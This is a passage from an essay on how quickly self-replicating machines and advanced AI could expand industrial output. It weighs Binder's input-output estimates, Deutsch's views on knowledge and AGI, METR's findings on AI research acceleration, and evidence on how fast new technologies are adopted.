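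A commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, and Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might design faster replicators than evolution did, but the true limit for an economy might also be slower than the rate at which fruit flies multiply, because fruit flies copy only themselves and not everything an economy contains.

Flies and rats also have the advantage of eating complex molecules that other organisms have made, while an industrial system has to start with rock. Duckweed, another commenter's example, is a fairer comparison because it grows from sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals, and it still doubles within days. But it only makes more duckweed. Binder makes a similar point about algae, which can double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. These examples show that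 physics allows fast copying, but not that something able to make steel and computer chips could copy itself as fast.

### Growth rates from an input-output table

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who has a doctorate in physics, started from the whole economy. An *input-output table* lists what each industry uses from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the US government still publishes these tables, along with data on each industry's buildings and equipment.

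A toy economy with only two industries, steel and machinery, shows how the calculation works. Suppose that robots do all the work for nothing, and that the industries need the following:

| | To make $100 of steel a year | To make $100 of machines a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up each year | $0 | $50 |
| Machines that must be in place | $100 | $100 |

To make $100 of machines a year, this economy uses $50 of steel. That takes $100 of machines in the machine factories and $50 in the steelworks, or $150 in all. If every new machine goes into a steelworks or a machine factory, the stock grows at 100/150, or 67% a year. The doubling time is ln 2/0.67, or about 12.5 months. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall to 57% and the doubling time would be just under 15 months.

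The growth rate also depends on how machines are divided between industries. This economy grows fastest with a third of its machines in steelmaking and two-thirds in machine-making. With a larger share in steelmaking, it would produce more steel than it could use.

With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists every industry's output. A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. The goal is to find the highest rate g at which all the industries can grow together without any running short. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing automaton, worked out how to do this.

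Binder applied the method to the 2017 US tables, which he divided into 398 industries. With free labour and factories running at their present hours, he found a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of about 14 months. He then added the costs of replacing workers, at $30,000 for a robot body plus the computers to control it. Other adjustments covered scarcer minerals, a switch to more expensive energy, delays in construction, and consumption. His growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

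| | Factories run as now | Factories run day and night, with stoppages | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| With the cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| With costlier mining and energy as well | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| With construction delays as well | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| With people consuming part of the output as well | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

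The cost of robots and computers makes little difference to the doubling time, because they are a small share of all the equipment the economy needs. Even if they cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be just over two years at present hours, before the later adjustments. Consumption makes the most difference. It is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on what people want rather than on how factories work.

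All of these doubling times are longer than the roughly four months that a three-year transition requires under the simple assumptions used earlier. The longest, three years, corresponds to a thirty-year transition. Binder thinks an automated economy would probably double in 9 to 14 months, before accounting for consumption. Ten doublings would then take roughly seven to twelve years, which is neither sudden nor gradual.

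Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, calls the basic estimate conservative because it assumes the production methods of 2017, which manufacturers designed around human workers earning human wages. The estimate also assumes no new inventions and no savings from producing on a larger scale. Binder considers it arguably conservative to assume that people reinvest only half of output, which gives a doubling time of 20 months. But his assumption that robots can do every job in production is not conservative.

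In a later part of the series, Binder let production methods change, but allowed only technology that exists or once existed. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year. Cheap robot labour would also make older methods that used more workers and less machinery worthwhile again. He estimates that these changes would give a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower end is close to what a three-year transition requires, but he describes the estimate as a "grab bag" of effects, several of them very uncertain.

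### Starting from the existing economy

The doubling times above assume an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. To reach that mix, the present US economy would have to raise machinery from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%.

On the other hand, ordinary industry could build many of the first automated factories, so they wouldn't all have to descend from a small seed. Let K be the value of the automated factories and I the amount that the rest of the economy invests in them each year. Then

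dK/dt = gK + I.

At first, nearly all the growth comes from investment, I, but later it comes from gK, as the factories multiply by themselves. Binder calculates that if the United States put 13% of its national income into automated production, roughly what it now spends on buildings and equipment, total output would double in about five years. If it put in only 0.1%, output would double in about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the factories multiply exponentially.

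Binder then modelled the change industry by industry, while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production could double within months. Energy would be the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. With factories running day and night, energy output would double after 2.4 years, quadruple after 3.8 and reach eight times its starting level after 4.9. If construction took half a year and people consumed half of output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

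The number of robots would grow from almost zero to tens of millions within a few years. Binder compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

This is faster than the calculation based on ten doublings suggests. A change from negligible to dominant within about five years would be much closer to sudden than gradual. But the model starts when robots can already replace every worker, so it leaves out the years of partial automation before that.

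### Energy payback

The energy needed to build a power supply limits how fast it can multiply. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, giving it an *energy payback time* of ten days. If all the panels' energy goes into making new panels, the stock grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. For a payback time of P, the growth rate can't exceed 1/P, so the doubling time can't be shorter than about 0.69 × P.

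A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that real solar panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. Because new panels can help power the production of more panels, the minimum doubling time is slightly shorter, between eight months and 2.8 years. This range counts only the energy needed to make the panels, and the factory would also need energy to build its machines and batteries.

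Binder found much the same limit in his own data. In an all-electric economy running on present-day solar panels, power generation would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, which implies a doubling time of at least 13 months. The whole economy would double in about 17 months. Binder agreed with another commenter that the four hours of battery storage in one of his solar estimates was not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Fossil fuels have an energy payback time of weeks, so they would allow faster growth for as long as people were able and willing to burn them.

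But the limit depends on the design of the panels. Today's panels contain a lot of material so that they can survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, that durability would be mostly wasted. Binder sketched a system of thin panels, batteries and power lines that would last about a year. He estimates that a version with storage and 1,000 km of transmission would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. When he included the factories that make the parts, and the time it takes to build them, the shortest doubling time was 16 days.

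Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet mass-produce. Binder also says robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does. So energy payback is an obstacle to doubling in much less than a year with today's solar panels, but not a permanent one.

### Construction delays

A factory produces nothing while people or robots are building it. Suppose that machines make new machines at a rate k, and that each new machine starts work after a delay of L years. The machines that start work today are the output of a population that was smaller L years ago, so growth settles at the rate g that satisfies

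g = k × e^(−gL).

If k is 0.8 a year and there is no delay, the doubling time is about ten months. With a delay of six months, it is about 14 months. If engineers then made the machines ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about three and a half months. For the industry to double every week with the same delay, the machines would have to be about three billion times as productive as they were originally.

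The learning-curve calculation assumes that growth speeds up in proportion as robots get cheaper. For that to happen, delays would have to fall along with costs. This is a serious problem for the calculation, since Binder lists several delays with a physical minimum, such as the time a chip factory needs before most of its chips work.

Delays slow growth much less when industry doubles about once a year. With average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's estimate of the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials throughout the project. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days.

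Mines can take much longer. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cited more than a decade to explore a site and establish that a mine is feasible, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 for construction. Davidson replied that a three-year construction time doesn't prevent annual doubling, because people could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. That is correct, but they would have to pay for those mines while the economy was still an eighth of the size it would be when they opened. This early spending slows growth in the equation above.

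### Would the data still apply at that speed?

The US economy grows by about 2% a year. In Binder's basic estimate, a fully automated industry grows about thirty times as fast, and in the fastest of his estimates from existing methods, almost a hundred times as fast. Data from today's economy may not apply to one growing that quickly.

In 1945, Leontief used input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points, though the economy wasn't doubling every year in between. Tables for other rich countries give similar results to the American ones. With free labour, doubling times range from about a year in France to 21 months in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, where Binder thinks the data are misleading. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on some peculiarity of the United States,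 but no country has ever grown this fast, so comparing countries can't show what would happen at that rate.

An average for a whole industry can also hide one machine that is very hard to make. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, and one singled out the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on them. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that investors could make up for slow deliveries by expanding production more. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a larger industry in his data might hide such a bottleneck. Finer data has so far raised his estimate, from 0.54 a year with 45 industries to 0.61 with 398. But even 398 industries are too few to show whether a single type of machine would delay all the others.

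Using the older US tables, Binder calculated how fast the economy could have copied itself in earlier decades if labour had been free, and found that the rate has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers became far more productive over that time, but largely by giving each worker more machinery, which saves labour and slows replication. So the falling costs in learning curves don't imply that factories have become quicker to copy. Manufacturers with free labour would presumably try to save on machinery instead, but the curves don't show how well they would succeed.

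Full automation is the most important assumption. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

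Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the few that remained. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of labour.

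## Would constructors still need people to program them?

Deutsch expects programming to remain as work for people even if machines take over everything else. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, that universal constructors would multiply exponentially by building one another, and that the robots they built would abolish physical toil. He disagrees with people who infer that humans would then have no role, because constructors only carry out programs and somebody would have to write a program for anything new.

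If he is right, growth would depend on how fast people make discoveries, and faster copying would matter much less. People who expect a rapid transition tend to assume that AI will make the discoveries too. Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion scenario, for instance, begins with AI that already matches top human experts at cognitive work.

### Obedience and invention

A universal constructor, like a universal computer, is obedient in that it does whatever its program specifies. Once someone has worked out how to make a good robot butler, anyone else who wants one can download the program. But someone who wants a thing nobody has ever made must write a new program or hire someone who can. Deutsch told Ferriss that "you need the disobedient things to program the obedient things." Writing a new program means creating knowledge, and he thinks only a mind that is free to disobey can do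 that.

Deutsch links invention to disobedience through his theory of knowledge, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In this theory, thinking starts with a problem, meaning a conflict between ideas. People guess at solutions and discard the guesses that don't survive criticism. Any idea can conflict with any other, including the goal the thinker began with. A human chess player might decide to play draughts instead, or that a good game matters more than winning, but a chess program never does. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he gave the example of gardeners, who work out what a garden should be while working on it. He thinks a mind with a fixed overriding goal couldn't be fully general.

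Deutsch has also come to think that disobedience is by far the main reason neither people nor societies are universal constructors. The investor Naval Ravikant, who took part in the Ferriss interview, illustrated the problem with the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. Calvin duplicates himself so that his copies can do his homework and chores, but none of the copies wants to.

The argument is weakest where it moves from rejecting ideas to rejecting orders. An inventor has to be able to throw out bad guesses, but engineers often do that while working to somebody else's specification. An engineer who has to make a pump quieter can be inventive about blades and bearings without questioning whether the customer should want a quiet pump. Deutsch could reply that specifications are often mistaken and that a good engineer notices, but that is true only of some projects. So an obedient system might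 be able to write many new programs, even if some of the most valuable ones need a person who can see that everyone is trying to solve the wrong problem.

### Wealth without quantities

Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations a person or society can bring about, which makes knowledge the main economic resource. Because wealth in this sense is a set rather than a number, two people's wealth can't always be ranked. Mozart knew how to write music and the banker Nathan Rothschild knew how to run a bank, but neither man's set of abilities contained the other's, so Deutsch sees no fundamental sense in which one was richer.

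On this view, an idea can create wealth before anyone acts on it. A geologist who realises that a certain rock is useful turns it into a resource without touching it. Deutsch told Ferriss that asteroids became more valuable as soon as somebody thought of mining them.

Deutsch expects money to lose its value eventually. Someone who can't paint can now pay an artist in gold for a portrait, but once machines can bring back gold from asteroids, it will get cheaper until artists no longer accept it. In the long run, Deutsch says, the only thing worth offering the artist will be knowledge of a kind the artist isn't good at creating. Similarly, someone who wrote a program for constructors would want another program in return. This is why he expects wealth to consist almost entirely of knowledge eventually. If everyone's constructor can make any object that has a program, owning a particular object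 is no great advantage.

He doesn't say how long the long run is. Until then, owners of copper mines or of land next to power stations can still charge for them.

A bigger problem with using this definition to forecast growth is that it leaves out quantity and speed. A machine that can build one house can also build a thousand, given enough time. On a strict reading, copying the machine therefore adds almost nothing to wealth, because a thousand machines can bring about much the same set of transformations as one. But a thousand machines could rebuild a town in the time that one machine took to build a house. Deutsch's conclusion that knowledge limits wealth therefore follows partly from how he defines wealth. It doesn't show that knowledge limits output, which is what economists measure when they talk about growth.

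### How far copying could go by itself

Replicating machines could go from producing a thousandth of all output to producing half of it without making any new products. They would only have to take over the production of steel, houses, cars and solar panels from existing factories. The transition could therefore be sudden even if nobody invented anything after the machines began to multiply.

A need for programmers also limits growth less than a need for mechanics would. If every factory needs twelve people on site, the number of qualified people limits the number of factories. But a program for making bicycles takes the same work to write whether one constructor uses it or a billion do. So programming doesn't limit the number of constructors, though it does limit the variety of things they can make.

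New kinds of goods would matter more as people got more of what they already wanted. Suppose people would buy 16 times as much of today's goods before they stopped wanting more. If output doubled every year, it would reach that level in four years, and all of it could come from existing designs. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as people thought of new things worth making. Deutsch's account of growth might be correct from the fifth year on, but few people would call the change in the first four years gradual.

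This example assumes that constructors already have programs for today's goods. At first they wouldn't, because manufacturers wrote their instructions for human workers. Factories also rely on a lot of what Deutsch calls knowledge that people can't put into words, such as a machinist's sense that a cut sounds wrong. A program would have to make this knowledge explicit or work without it. Suppose that 100,000 products matter to the economy and that each takes one engineer a year to convert into a program. Ten thousand engineers would then need ten years, during which the number of constructors might be able to grow much faster than the range of products they could make. If AI made each engineer ten times as fast, the work would take one year.

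Invention also matters if the first machines are slow. If their number doubles every three years, the transition takes thirty years unless somebody improves the design. In both cases, the speed of the transition depends much more on how quickly new programs appear than on whether a person writes them.

### Deutsch's case against an AI takeoff

Deutsch has long thought that computers could create knowledge, because he regards thinking as a kind of computation. He reserves the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a program that can create new explanations as people do. He considers today's AI almost the opposite. Programmers improve a chess engine or a chatbot by ruling out bad moves or wrong answers, and he told Ferriss that there are a trillion ways of being wrong for every way of being right. Nobody could list in advance the outputs an AGI should avoid, because nobody can predict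 which new ideas will be good.

He also would not accept a test based on what a system does, since an AGI might have good reasons not to cooperate. In the Sana interview, he said the sign he was waiting for was a book or paper with a theory that explained what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties would have it. This standard is reasonable for understanding minds but less useful for forecasting an economy, because a working program for a better motor has the same effect on production whether or not anyone can explain how the system that wrote it thinks.

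He told Sana that he writes perhaps twice as fast with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that AI could greatly increase the rate of progress, as printing and computers did. He also warned against assuming that efficiency gains must be small, because if people are going about something in entirely the wrong way, the possible gain has no limit. But he doubts that an AGI would add more to progress than an extra human being would.

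Deutsch gave several reasons. The world already has billions of people, and most of their creativity is wasted. An AGI would be a person, with a person's rights, and the first thing it owned would be the computer it ran on. To copy itself, it would have to get another computer and give up any claim to it, as a donor gives up any claim to a kidney, so Deutsch expects copying to be rare. He also argued that an exact copy of someone would add almost nothing to the economy, because under the law of comparative advantage people gain from trade because they differ, whereas a billion copies of him, for example, would all want the same perfect job.

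The argument about clones is not convincing. Comparative advantage explains why different people gain by trading with one another, but it doesn't imply that a second identical worker is useless. A town with one doctor and a long queue of patients would be much better off with two copies of that doctor. Gustav Söderström of Spotify, one of the interviewers, asked whether two of Deutsch working in parallel would achieve more than one. Deutsch answered that two lifetimes in succession would be better, because two copies at the same time would be doing the same thing. That might be true if both chose the same problem in physics, but if 100,000 products need programs, the copies can work on different ones. Groupthink among copies, which critics of *Rebooting the singularity* worried about, would mainly be a problem in research where nobody knows what to try.

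The argument about property is better, but universal constructors would weaken it. They could make computers as easily as anything else, so hardware would be cheap. An AGI might still refuse to copy itself or to design pumps, and an economy that relied on AGIs would have to offer them something they wanted.

Deutsch also told Ferriss he was inclined to think that an AGI wouldn't need much computing power, because what is missing is a philosophical theory of what the program should do. If he is right, the world already has enough computers to run a vast number of AGIs, and the supply of creative minds could jump soon after somebody worked out the theory. That single discovery could mostly remove the knowledge bottleneck, which would weaken the case for a gradual spread.

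Better schools and institutions could presumably help the billions of people whose creativity goes to waste, but not quickly. In January 2022, the interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch's view that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He cited a survey in which 21–24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, and asked whether they too could explain quantum computing. Even if Deutsch is right about what they could learn in principle, it would take a generation or more to find out, while machines that double every year would multiply about a billionfold in thirty years.

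### Faster minds

Deutsch accepts that an AGI on faster hardware would think faster, and that this would speed up some kinds of progress. His example is pure mathematics, where someone who thinks ten times as fast gets ten times as much done. His counterexample is an astronomer who launches a satellite and has to wait three years for the data, because faster hardware wouldn't shorten that wait.

He adds that people can use fast computers too, so an AGI would have no special advantage. This seems wrong, at least for people as they are now. A faster computer finishes a person's calculations sooner, but the person still reads the results, thinks about them and decides what to try next at the same speed. An AGI running on a faster computer would do all of these faster too. People could only match it by moving much more of their thinking onto computers, or by leaving more of the decisions to AI.

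Deutsch continued to play down the differences between AGIs and people in the podcast conversation *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (February 2026), where he defended the view that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. If he is right, a world with AGIs would need the institutions that already restrain people, such as free criticism and the rule of law. But those institutions work at human speed, and a transition would count as sudden if change outpaced them.

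### What AI had achieved by late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's statement in January 2024 that evolution and human thought were the only things known to create knowledge. A proof that nobody had before is new knowledge in any ordinary sense. He also cannot easily treat mathematics as a special case, because he holds that people create mathematical knowledge the way they create all knowledge, by guessing and criticising.

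When AI systems prove famous theorems, Deutsch could point out that people chose the problems. He likes to tell the story of the mathematician David Hilbert, who heard Einstein lecture on gravity, went home and wrote down the equations of general relativity, which had taken Einstein years. In Deutsch's telling, Hilbert didn't understand what he had written. Einstein's achievement was to see that there was a problem. Hilbert only had to solve it, and these AI systems are perhaps in his position.

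Having AI write the programs would be enough to transform manufacturing, even if people still had to say what they wanted. Asking for a quieter pump takes a minute, far less time than writing the program to make one. People would still be needed, as customers are, but their number would hardly limit how fast new designs appeared.

Mathematics is still the most favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof step by step without anyone having to build anything. Research on AI itself is a little closer to engineering, because researchers have to run experiments. There is now a direct estimate of how much AI speeds up this research.

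METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, took an unusually close look inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

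METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from companies other than Anthropic are included. Bot Mutiny reports that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

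Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. He adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that ability jumped once without a lasting change in pace, so the case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

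Even so, a doubling at one leading company is strong evidence that AI can already supply some of the knowledge that Deutsch expects to come from people. It doesn't show that AI could do this without people, because Anthropic's researchers were working throughout.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the speed-up in the researchers' own work must be much larger than the speed-up in results. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her calculation can be adapted to the design of machines.

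AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If both have been contributing equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If computing power has been contributing half as much as algorithms, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

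Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour, L, and on experiments, E. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

rate of progress = constant × L^½ × E^½.

If the supply of experiments doesn't change, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates that it takes very roughly ten times as much. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra compares the effect to putting researchers in a bubble where they live through ten days for each day outside. This is better than having ten times as many colleagues, because large teams get in one another's way.

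A tenfold gain in labour therefore only about doubles results, even in a field where most experiments run on computers. Designing machines probably depends more on experiments. If labour has an exponent of ¼ in the formula instead of ½, and experiments have ¾, ten times the labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times when the exponents are equal. Nobody has measured these exponents for a self-replicating factory, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly the benefit falls as experiments matter more.

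### Debugging a machine

Deutsch explained to Ferriss why testing takes so long. When physicists switch on a new piece of apparatus, it doesn't work, and it may not work until about the fiftieth try. Each time, they have to guess what went wrong. They may have forgotten to plug something in, bought a poor transistor, or used the wrong instrument. He compared the process to debugging a computer program and said he was in awe of the people who do it.

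Suppose a new machine tool also takes 50 attempts, each with three weeks of thought and one week of building and testing. The whole job takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the job takes 65 weeks. Even if thinking took no time, building and testing would still take 50. The same overall speed-up, about threefold, would cut the 25 years of design work in the earlier example of successive replicating machines to about eight.

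Eight years is much shorter than 25, but still much longer than the hours or days in which software can revise itself. The eight-year figure also depends on AI being as helpful with mechanical problems, such as jammed bearings, as it is with AI research. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the results carry over to more complicated real-world work. Diagnosing a machine that has stopped for no obvious reason is an example of a task without a clear answer.

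Better simulations could replace some of the attempts. Replicating machines could speed up the rest, because they could build test equipment as well as copies of themselves. This would increase E in Cotra's formula. If both labour and experiments increased tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast whatever the exponents were. In the machine tool example, constructors might build ten versions for each round of tests. Trying ten versions at once is less informative than trying them in turn, since nobody can use the first failure to improve the second version. But if each round were as informative as five successive attempts, ten rounds would be enough, and with fast thinking the job would take 13 weeks.

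So copying and discovery are less separate than Deutsch suggests when he divides obedient builders from disobedient programmers. Each doubling of the machines could double the number of experiments, and each useful result could shorten the next doubling. This would work best for short tests that are easy to run in parallel. More machines wouldn't help Deutsch's astronomer, who would still have to wait three years however many satellites they built.

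Engineers also have to wait to learn how long a part will last, because wear takes time to appear and tests that speed up wear can give misleading results. But rapid growth would shorten the wait for parts that only have to last about a year, like Binder's thin solar panels.

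## What would hold back adoption once the machines worked?

Even machines that could double in number every year would change an economy only as fast as people adopted them. Adoption usually follows an *S-curve*. Only a few people use a new technology at first, then most others adopt it within a fairly short time, and growth slows when few potential users are left.

The economist Zvi Griliches gave a classic analysis in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of how American farmers switched to a new kind of maize seed. He fitted a logistic curve to the data from each region:

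share of users = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Here K is the ceiling, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the steepness. Adoption takes 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. In Iowa, r was about 1, so that rise took between four and five years. Farmers in Alabama started about a decade later, largely because seed companies were slower to breed varieties that suited the South.

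Griliches distinguished when adoption starts from how fast it then grows, which is useful for thinking about constructors. An obstacle that only delays the start leaves the transition just as sudden. An obstacle makes the transition gradual only if it slows adoption after the start or limits it to a low level.

### Electric motors, tractors and computers

The economic historian Paul David described a much slower case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached half about two decades later. On a logistic curve through those two points, the share would take about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

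In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But these changes required a new factory design, and few owners wanted to scrap an old factory that still ran well. Engineers also needed time to learn what the new layout made possible.

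Buyers may also wait for a better version. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), studied the tractor, which took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace the horse on American farms. They concluded that farmers had good reasons to wait, because tractors kept improving and, while wages were low, horses remained a reasonable choice even though they took more labour.

Firms that bought computers also had to change how they worked. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5% a year to more than 2.5% for roughly a decade. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that firms first had to invest in new procedures and training.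 They cited evidence that each dollar of computers in a large firm was associated with about ten dollars of stock market value, which suggests that the machines were the smaller part of the investment.

### Would machines that build themselves spread faster?

Replicating machines would weaken two of the causes of slow adoption. They could increase their own supply, whereas a farmer in 1920 could not use one tractor to make another. They could also put up new buildings of the kind that electrification required.

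Old equipment would be one obstacle. An owner who has already paid for a factory will keep running it as long as its output sells for more than the wages, energy and materials it uses. Suppose those costs come to $80 per item. If a new automated factory could make the item for $90, including the cost of the factory itself, it would not displace the old one. If replication brought the full cost down to $60, the owner would do better to replace the old factory at once, however many years of use it had left.

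Buyers might also wait for a better version. Ignoring interest, waiting a year pays only if the machine's price will fall by more than the machine would earn in that year. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. At that rate, it would earn about $260,000 a year. Even if the price halved every year, a buyer who waited a year would give up $260,000 to save $15,000. The robot's earnings would fall as robots became common, but waiting is unlikely to hold back early growth.

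Building more machines does less to speed up reorganisation and learning. Binder argues that AI workers would spread more like skilled labourers arriving in an economy than like cars or trains, since an employer could give them a task and expect them to do it. He adds that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. He thinks slow diffusion could delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

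This is a good argument about the date of the transition but a weaker one about its speed, because slow diffusion can also make the transition more gradual once it has started. Electrification was slow for decades after the first motors went on sale. Binder's comparison with skilled workers is more relevant here. A robot that fits into an existing job resembles hybrid seed, which farmers could plant in the same fields. A universal constructor that replaced a firm's suppliers would require far more reorganisation, as electric motors did. New firms could avoid some of this reorganisation by building automated factories from scratch, and could then compete for the old firms' customers.

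Recent AI tools have spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 129,134 software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It estimated that 16–23% had adopted coding agents, AI systems that can write whole sets of changes from a description, within months of the agents' appearance. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared yet. But using a tool does not necessarily mean finishing more work with it.

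### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured the difference using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active exactly a year earlier, because developers working at the same time might have been using AI privately. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and for agents that write and edit code alongside the person.

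| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Agents working with a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases of finished software | 10% | 20% |

When Demirer and colleagues included agents that work on their own, the tools together raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Developers might have adopted the tools when they were about to be busy anyway, so the researchers ran the same test on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

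The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to check, combine and release the code. They model each stage as needing both the output of the stage before, x, and human effort, h. With their fitted values, and with x and h both equal to 1 before the tool arrives, the output of a stage is

y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If h stays at 1, y can never exceed 1.59, however large x becomes, so an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. After all five later stages, releases would increase by only about 9%, almost exactly what the model gives for autocomplete's 228%.

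This limit holds only if people still do all the later work at the same pace. Developers who spend less time typing could spend more time reviewing, which would raise h. AI can also take over later stages. Agents working alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they could submit finished proposals themselves. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. Their data on developers end in December 2025, before today's stronger agents arrived.

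Customers were another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces in the study and changed little in the fourth. People didn't use new apps more in the first three months after launch in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest audience. Either the extra apps were poor, or people needed more time to discover them.

Physical production has similar later stages, such as inspection, delivery and installation. RepRap is an early example, since the number of printers took far longer to double than one printer took to make parts for another. If replicating machines did only the manufacturing, the steps left to people would slow growth. The longer people kept those steps for themselves, the more gradual the transition would be.

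### Land, permits and safety rules

Good sites near ports, water and power lines are much scarcer than land in general, and their owners or neighbours may object to a factory. A whole country is unlikely to run short of land. A large solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the year, so matching all the electricity the United States now generates would take about 50,000 square kilometres, or half a percent of its area.

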